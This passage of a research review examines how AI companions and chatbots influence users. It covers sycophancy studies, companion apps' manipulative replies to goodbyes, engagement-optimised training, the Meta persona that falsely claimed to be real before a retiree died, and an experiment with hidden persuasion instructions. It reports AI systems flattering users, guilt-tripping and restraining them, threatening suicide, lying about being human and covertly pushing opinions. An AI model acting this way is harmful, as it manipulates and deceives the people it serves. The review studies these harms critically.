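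In half of the advice conversations, the model had access to the participant's background and survey answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues think the gain may be larger with commercial chatbots, which can draw on tens or hundreds of earlier conversations.

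Participants did not become much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI model rated as high-stakes, based on how serious, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers did not control how serious the problems or the advice were, and most people brought fairly minor issues.

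These figures are hard to compare with the results of persuasion experiments. The participants had chosen the subject and wanted help with it, and the chatbot had no goal of its own. Some people probably took advice to do what they already had in mind, such as sleeping more or updating a CV. The results also rely on participants' own reports, and people may say they followed sensible advice to make a good impression. The 59.5% in the hobby group shows how readily people report following almost any suggestion. The 16-point difference between the groups (10 to 22) is a better guide to the influence of personal advice than the headline figure, though it may partly reflect the hobby chatbot giving less advice.

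Two to three weeks later, the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot felt no better than those who had discussed a hobby. A chatbot's advice can evidently affect what people do without helping them much.

A companion that gives advice every day would have many more chances to influence its user than GPT-4o had in 20 minutes. The experiment does not show whether people would follow a larger share of a companion's advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them or sought their approval. Sycophancy overall was not linked to following advice, and the amount of flattery was not randomly assigned.

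### Flattery and the wish to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did assign flattery at random. They first measured how common it was by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

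In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply from an AI. Some replies approved of the person's actions, and others agreed with the forum that the person was at fault. People who read an approving reply were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with a flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to make amends than those with a more critical one, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also gave themselves a rating about one point higher for being in the right.

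Participants in both experiments rated the flattering AI as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. It was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may be how it changed people's minds. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

Both experiments compared a flattering AI with a critical one, and neither had a comparison group that used no AI, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise. The researchers asked about intentions but did not check whether anyone apologised. The live experiment used past conflicts, and the researchers asked for fairly minor ones.

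People on Reddit may be unusually critical, so comparing models with them may overstate how far the models differ from human advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from randomly chosen participants on the same decision. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%. Both very rarely challenged the person outright.

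This is the best evidence that a typical companion's behaviour can affect how people treat others, because Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models are also more sycophantic. But flattery pushes people in a direction they already favour. A companion used to change its user's vote would have to stop agreeing with the user at some point. It might flatter the user for weeks to win their trust and then use that trust to argue for something unwelcome, but none of these experiments tried this.

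### From trust to action

Maier and colleagues also tested whether trusting an adviser more changes how people behave. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

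People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers and found its advice more convincing. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.92 SD, so if ratings follow a bell curve, the average person advised by the AI trusted their adviser more than about 82% of those advised by a human did. But they did not donate more. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences were statistically significant.

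The AI and human advisers had little reason to produce different donations, because the average amount they suggested, when they suggested one, was about £36 for both. ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the person it was advising, since it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money. The experiment shows that people can trust an AI more without acting differently, but it did not test what would happen if a trusted AI pushed for something. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with Save the Children, an AI instructed to raise money did increase donations.

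A chatbot also does not seem to need to be more likeable to influence people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and others with a chatbot that did not. Their judgements shifted only after the persuasive conversations, although they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The shift was larger two weeks later. Most persuasive effects fade, so this result needs to be replicated in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

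Warmth could make AI more persuasive by increasing attachment and then trust, but only the first of these steps has solid experimental support. In a randomised trial, people became more attached to warm models than to cold ones. It is mostly an assumption that attachment then leads to trust. Kirk and colleagues measured whether people felt understood and wanted to rely on the chatbot, which is different from believing what it says. Flattery did increase trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but those conversations were too short for much attachment to form.

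The evidence that trust changes opinions is only correlational, and in Maier and colleagues' experiment, more trust did not change what people did with their money. No published experiment has followed people as they grew attached to an AI to see whether they then changed a political opinion or took a real action. The unreported parts of Kirk and colleagues' trial may come closest.

A companion might be persuasive without any of these steps. People who have no relationship with a chatbot already follow its advice and change their opinions after a single conversation, so a relationship could matter mainly because it brings people back before the effect has faded. The companion's influence would then depend on how often the subject came up and how long the user kept talking.

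## How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

Researchers built or instructed most of the chatbots in the experiments so far, but companies sell companion apps and benefit when users keep talking. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how consumers use AI, and his colleagues examined what these apps write when a user is about to leave. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes their working paper. The researchers found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before leaving. People close social media apps without such notice, so a feed has no equivalent moment to respond.

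### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the app's reply. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and sorted those they judged manipulative into six types.

| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
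| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not mentioned leaving | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two types. On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced none. The researchers' headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

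The most common type of reply was mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say. Replies in which the character physically restrains the user are harder to defend, although people use several of these apps to role-play with fictional characters, and grabbing someone's arm may be part of the role. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the differences between apps may partly reflect the characters. The conversations were short and came from new accounts or fresh chats, so the rates may differ for someone who has used a companion for a year.

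### About 80 extra seconds

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. Participants then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app that ended with one of the same five replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table combines the average results of the two experiments.

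| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) | Wish to criticise it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

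All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. The Harvard Gazette reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which is for the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The hook added 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

Some of that increase is ordinary conversation, since a question or an unfinished sentence invites a reply more than "Goodbye and take care" does. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of the replies were polite, sometimes reassuring the chatbot, and 15% were hostile.

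Participants in this experiment said goodbye because the software prompted them to. Someone who has to catch a bus might be harder to delay. But paid participants had a reason to finish quickly, and they did not know until afterwards that they would be paid for the extra minutes.

### Curiosity, anger and guilt

Curiosity best explains why the hook worked. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who received the hook rated their curiosity 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it seems to work even without much of a relationship.

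Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign anger at random, and asked people to recall their feelings after the chat.

Guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers had doubted that an unfamiliar chatbot could produce much guilt in 15 minutes, and a companion of several months might produce more. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. Some felt responsible for their companion's feelings. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to leave a Character.AI companion, which replied that it would kill itself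 if she did. A user had based that companion on a character in a novel who had a mental illness.

Both women's relationships with their companions had ended by the time of the interviews, as had those of four other participants. The pleas may have delayed some of these departures but did not prevent them. The study can't show how common such pleas are, because the researchers recruited participants online, in some cases by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships. It does show that chatbots other than companion apps can also encourage users to keep talking. When a student who used ChatGPT as a companion left for school, it told him it wanted to hear about his day that evening.

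### Which tactics hurt the company

The clingiest replies, restraint and emotional neglect, made people much more likely to say they would leave the app, criticise it or hold the company legally responsible. The curiosity hook had no detectable effect on any of these, although it was the best at keeping people in the chat.

In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing when a curiosity hook manipulates them. His own data are less clear, since people who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They may have noticed the manipulation but not minded it. A summary of a later version of the study, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that the hook arouses less curiosity when people think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

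These ratings come from people who imagined using an app after reading two messages. Users who are fond of a companion might forgive more, or feel more hurt.

Among the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish, 79 used emotional neglect and only 58 used a curiosity hook. A company that had tuned its farewells using results like those above would have dropped the emotional neglect and kept the curiosity hooks, so these counts are some evidence against careful tuning, at least of farewells. The researchers say they do not know whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from training.

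### How training could produce such replies

Researchers at Chai have described a training method that could produce clingy farewells even if no one intended them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a second model to choose the draft reply most likely to keep the user talking. Hackenburg and colleagues later selected persuasive replies in the same way, so a company that can select for longer conversations could also select for changes in users' opinions, if it could measure those changes.

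The simplest version of Chai's method counted a reply as a success if the user sent another message and as a failure if the conversation ended there. A goodbye that let the user leave therefore counted as a failure, and a model trained on enough of these examples could learn to avoid such replies.

In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. But in De Freitas's audit two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. Training for longer conversations may not always produce many such replies, or Chai may have changed its methods in the meantime.

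### What a longer conversation is worth

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion companies profit from the loneliness they promise to relieve, which they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Most of the companies' income comes from subscriptions, along with paid extras such as romantic content. A user who feels better and makes friends may cancel, while one who becomes dependent keeps paying and supplies more data. The article is a theoretical analysis of business models and marketing, and does not measure whether companies act on this incentive or whether users become lonelier.

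A feed funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, because it can show them more ads. US states are suing Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hold children's attention for longer and longer, and a court has refused to end the case before trial (California Attorney General, *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, 2026). A companion company with subscribers has a weaker reason to prolong any one session, because the monthly fee stays the same and each extra reply uses computing power.

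Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use. At that rate, the 82 seconds that a curiosity hook added would be worth

82 ÷ 3,600 × $0.03 ≈ $0.0007,

or about 70 cents for every thousand goodbyes. The same firm estimated that advertising could increase revenue per hour fivefold, which would raise this to about $3.40. These sums are small for a company that risks annoying its customers, so the larger prize must be users who return, upgrade or keep subscribing. Longer conversations also supply material for improving the product, as Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, points out.

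*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, tended to have fewer sessions overall. This is only a correlation, and Chai's randomised test suggests the opposite. But Chai lengthened conversations by choosing more engaging replies throughout, which is different from delaying users who are trying to leave.

Muldoon and Parke expect the two business models to converge. They compare companion apps to Google and Facebook before those companies turned to advertising, and note that Character.AI did not rule out advertising when it sought investment in 2023. They leave out general-purpose assistants, whose makers have different incentives. But most people who use AI for company seem to use general-purpose assistants.

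### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Meta already combines the two businesses by offering companion chatbots inside the messaging service of an advertising-funded social network. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, left home to meet one of them, a persona called "Big sis Billie". He fell on the way to the train and died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events for Reuters from the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

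Wongbandue had never fully recovered from a stroke in 2017 and was waiting for a dementia screening. He first suggested that Billie, the chatbot, visit him. Billie turned the conversation romantic, proposed a meeting that weekend and, when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, wrote "I'm REAL". It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. He went even though his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police.

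The evidence that the chatbot led to the man's trip is unusually strong for a single case. One case usually can't show what caused someone's action, because nobody knows what the person would otherwise have done. But this woman existed only in the chat, and his family found no sign of anyone else he might have been visiting, so the trip is very hard to explain without the chatbot. That makes it a clear example of AI influencing a serious action in the physical world. The fall was an accident that could have happened on any hurried walk to the station.

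The case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether someone in better health would have gone. The chatbot flirted, lied about being a person and gave him an address, and one transcript isn't enough to tell how much each of these influenced him. His daughter thinks the lie was decisive. His wife at first suspected a human scammer, who might have lured him just as easily, so the case isn't evidence that AI is more persuasive than people or social media feeds. It also provides little evidence about long relationships, since the whole transcript is about a thousand words.

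Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas still suggested meeting users and claimed to be real. Meta's internal rules, which Reuters obtained, did not forbid either behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to two people familiar with the discussions. Meta declined to comment on the death.

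Wongbandue's mistake seems to be rare. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI but still respond to it emotionally. The notices that many US bills require would therefore help someone in Wongbandue's situation more than a user who knows the companion is software and still feels guilty about leaving.

### From staying online to buying or voting

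Staying in a chat for another minute takes almost no effort and requires no change of mind. A person can be curious about what a chatbot will write next without believing the chatbot, and someone who has just been angered by a clingy reply is probably hard to persuade. De Freitas's experiments therefore show that companion-style replies can change a small action, but not that they would change a vote.

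A persuader could still use the extra time. Eighty-two seconds is roughly long enough to read one of the 294-word messages the AI sent in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. But a goodbye is an awkward moment for a political message, and one more message adds little to what a companion could say over months of conversation.

Some companion apps use curiosity hooks to sell directly. Muldoon and Parke describe companions that sent users voice messages they had not asked for, with a note about how intimate it felt to send one, and then charged them to listen. Neither they nor De Freitas's team measured how many people pay, and paying to hear a message is a bigger step than typing "what is it?" to a chatbot for free.

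## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday use

Many people use a companion for months, so its operator could spread a political argument over dozens of ordinary conversations instead of pressing it in one. The political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this approach in the summer of 2026 and published the results in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot was a general-purpose assistant, not a companion, but people used it for weeks and mostly chose what to talk about, unlike participants in the survey experiments.

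### An assistant with a private goal

The researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude, including web search and a voice mode. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people signed up. Participants who already used AI could bring a document in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. For four weeks they did small tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

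In early August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the government to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 used the ordinary version for the same period, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

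Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot had to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then mention UBI as one idea under discussion and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came. A second AI model looked for mentions that seemed forced, and the software deleted some of these before the participant saw them.

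Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected people's opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have firm views, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied guaranteed incomes as a response to jobs lost to AI.

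### A tenfold difference

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in attitude (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a mock ballot (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Stronger sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

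On a bell curve, the hidden arguments would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 0 to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers preregistered a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the direction the chatbot argued.

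The mock ballot is a rougher measure. The researchers counted support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and neutral or opposed answers as votes against, so a shift from neutral to mild support changed a person's vote. They devised this analysis after the experiment. The 1-point effect could easily be zero (−1.6 to 3.7), but the 21-point effect is much more certain (16.9 to 24.9).

The effect of the hidden persuasion also showed no clear upward trend over the eight weeks. Participants answered one of the UBI questions every week, and the seven estimates taken during that period ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD.

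These results also allow a rough comparison between a chatbot in everyday use and a feed. Seven weeks with X's algorithm switched on moved political opinions by 0.12 SD, and six months of re-ranked feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The chatbot's hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, close to the smaller of these and well below the larger, even though the chatbot was set up to persuade and X's algorithm apparently was not. The three experiments measured different opinions in different groups of people, and the intervals for the chatbot and X overlap. Still, the results don't suggest that an assistant with a hidden agenda changes opinions more than a feed does.

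### Separating reach from strength

A small average effect can mean that the message reached few people, that it had little effect on those it reached, or both. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and displayed suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. They did this for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

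Some of those mentions contained no real argument for the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD per person reached. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered such an argument. If a vaguer mention influenced some of them, 0.07 is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

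The open conversation moved people by about 0.36 SD, nearly 11 times the chatbot's average effect of 0.034 SD across the whole group. The chatbot reached only half the group, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five is due to weaker messages, which moved the people they reached about a fifth as much as the open conversation did.

### Why a passing mention does little

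Someone who asks for help with a household budget may skim a sentence about UBI, and has no particular reason to think about it or object. In the open conversation, the chatbot could answer objections, and it wrote about four times as many words about UBI.

The quality of the mentions probably mattered too. The arguments against UBI often began by admitting its benefits, while the arguments for it tended to be direct. The hidden chatbot moved initial opponents of UBI by 0.057 SD and initial supporters by only 0.022 SD. Supporters were not harder to persuade in general, because the open conversation moved them more than it moved opponents (0.42 and 0.22 SD). The researchers made these comparisons after the experiment, so the results are only suggestive.

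In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, single conversations with the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively, so weak models do not explain the result.

Secrecy doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, since a hidden instruction can evidently persuade people who are already discussing the subject. Before the UBI experiment, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, and the effect was no longer detectable after nine.

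Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. People answered questions about UBI minutes after the open conversation, but days or weeks after many of the hidden mentions. About a quarter of those who took the final survey had had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that offered an opening to bring up UBI. Among them, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole group. This pattern fits an effect that fades quickly, although the subgroup was not randomly chosen.

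The open conversation's effect probably faded as well. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small. If about 40% of the open effect had lasted a month, as in the British experiment with GPT-4o, it would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD. That would still be four times the hidden chatbot's average effect and twice its effect on the people it reached.

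The result is also some evidence against the idea that many small nudges add up. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The arguments had no greater effect on the people who heard more of them. But the two groups differed by only about one conversation, so the comparison is a poor test of what a companion could do in several hundred.

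### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group were somewhat more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that the platform was biased (by 0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so most people probably noticed little. But in standard deviations, they are more than three times as large as the change in opinion the operator would have gained.

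Despite this damage, the hidden-persuasion group trusted the platform about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid to use the platform, and might have stopped using it otherwise.

Each participant had about 18 conversations that offered some opening to bring up UBI, and the chatbot used only 11% of those openings. An operator who used all of them would raise the subject about nine times as often. Velez and colleagues argue that this would make the persuasion easier to detect and drive users away. Their data support the claim about detection, since people found the open conversation far more biased and pushy than the hidden mentions. The evidence on losing users is weaker and rests on what people said they would do.

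### From an assistant to a companion

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. Participants had a financial reason to talk to the chatbot ten times a week, and the researchers steered them towards economics in the final weeks. Politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to UBI, so the subject does not divide people neatly by party. Opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate should be harder to change, and users rarely bring up elections. Someone who talks to a companion about loneliness may give it even fewer chances to bring up economic policy.

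Other features of the study, however, suggest that a commercial companion could be more persuasive. The chatbot had no warm personality, and participants had used it for only four weeks when the persuasion began. The researchers changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, and such training made small open models considerably more effective in the British experiments. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

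A companion may not need to wait for the user to raise a political topic, either. An assistant that volunteers an opinion on welfare policy in the middle of a recipe seems strange, but friends often share opinions unprompted. Some companion apps already send unprompted messages. A companion could mention a story it had supposedly been thinking about, and the user might find this charming rather than suspicious. Nobody has tested whether that would work, and a user who noticed a political pattern might feel more betrayed by a companion than by an assistant.

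People who already trusted the platform were the group most like companion users. The hidden arguments moved them by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for people who did not trust it. But if trust made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. The researchers also did not assign trust at random, and people who trust a new chatbot may be easier to persuade in general. Even if the gap is real, 0.060 SD is only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

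The experiment has less bearing on personal decisions. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, but companion users often talk about their health, spending and relationships. If an operator wanted to sell something or discourage a user from seeing friends, the companion would have openings almost every day. The user would also have come to discuss the subject, as in the social media test. Participants' opinions on UBI were protected because it rarely came up, and personal decisions would have much less of that protection.

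### Why laboratory persuasion is hard to see in the world

Two commentators had already questioned how much the laboratory results mean. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that chatbots can change people's minds, but calls this the easy part. Simon thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift a view that someone already holds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news even if they use AI widely, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

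In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion outside the laboratory and found almost none. According to the paper, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements during the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but Democrats beat theirs by about four points in key races.

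This is weak evidence about chatbots because an advertisement made with AI, like any other advertisement, cannot answer a viewer's objections. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about UBI, which moved the mock ballot by 21 points, the campaign would have gained 0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.4 points among the voters it targeted. The real gain was probably much smaller, because only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, and votes for candidates are harder to change than opinions on UBI.

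Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report covers operations OpenAI had caught, and a more successful one might have stayed hidden. In addition, these operations posted on social media, where a message has to compete with everything else in the feed.

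Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Hackenburg and colleagues' experts argued under the same favourable conditions, so the AI's victory over them shows that it is better at persuading willing listeners, but not how many people would listen.

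Experiments can also make AI look less persuasive than it is. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the model's written arguments above about 78% of the human ones. Researchers in Zurich later let the model post on the forum in secret, and it changed minds more often than 98% of real users. It also lied freely, for example by pretending to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing such methods, but they would not stop a dishonest operator.

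The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them may not be due to the lies. People on that forum also post their opinions to have them challenged, so the model did not have to find an audience or steer anyone towards a subject, which are the problems Simon and Tadepalli describe. Linch reaches a similar practical conclusion, judging that AI is better than professional persuaders in the laboratory but probably not outside it.

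A second reply is that most laboratory tests measure attitude change within a single text conversation. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines persuasion more broadly to include long relationships and building a political movement, and expects AI to surpass the best humans at it before long. Linch concedes that AI persuasion has had little visible effect so far. The case for concern is a forecast, so the failures of 2026 cannot refute it.

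Companion operators already have the attention that Simon considers so hard to get, which weakens the sceptics' argument in one respect. But the UBI experiment shows that people can give a chatbot their attention without giving it to the subject its operator wants to persuade them about. The experiment's participants held tens of thousands of conversations, yet the attempts to persuade them mostly failed.

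Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a 1-point shift could decide a close election without anyone being able to identify it in the results. In an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future but could slowly erode trust in institutions, which an experiment on opinions about one policy would not detect.

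### A warning before the conversation

If people resist persuasion once they know about it, a warning might protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph lesson with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read it before talking to a chatbot that would try to change their political views. The lesson explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that a model prompted to persuade or manipulate may present only one side of an issue.

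In the first experiment, 1,992 participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (37% to 59%).

The absolute reduction was modest because the shifts were not very large without the warning. People who saw no warning moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, although this average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16). The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the other, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning.

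The warning did not make people detectably more suspicious of AI in general. Their trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 more than unwarned participants' trust did, a difference that could be due to chance (−2.4 to 0.7). This matters because a warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot said would also make them reject its good advice. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned users would still accept accurate information that they needed.

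Telling people that a chatbot may have an agenda seems to work better than telling them it is a chatbot, which made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees. Warnings may work less well for shopping than for politics, since the warning and label in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment had no clear effect. People may mind a hidden political aim more than a hidden advertisement, or they may care less about which novel they get than about politics.

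The finding is also relevant to the UBI experiment, whose consent form mentioned persuasive material. If that warning halved the effect of the hidden arguments, people without a warning would have moved by about 0.07 SD on average, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The warning probably reduced the effect by less than half, because participants read the form weeks before the hidden arguments began.

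Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before a conversation that could be as short as three exchanges. A companion's user who sees the same warning every day for a year may stop reading it, and one who has come to regard the chatbot as a friend may decide that the warning is about other people's chatbots.

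## Why private conversations are hard to inspect

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. These ranged from baseball to sinus treatments, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Outsiders noticed at once because Grok was replying publicly on X, where anyone could see that it had made similar claims to other people.

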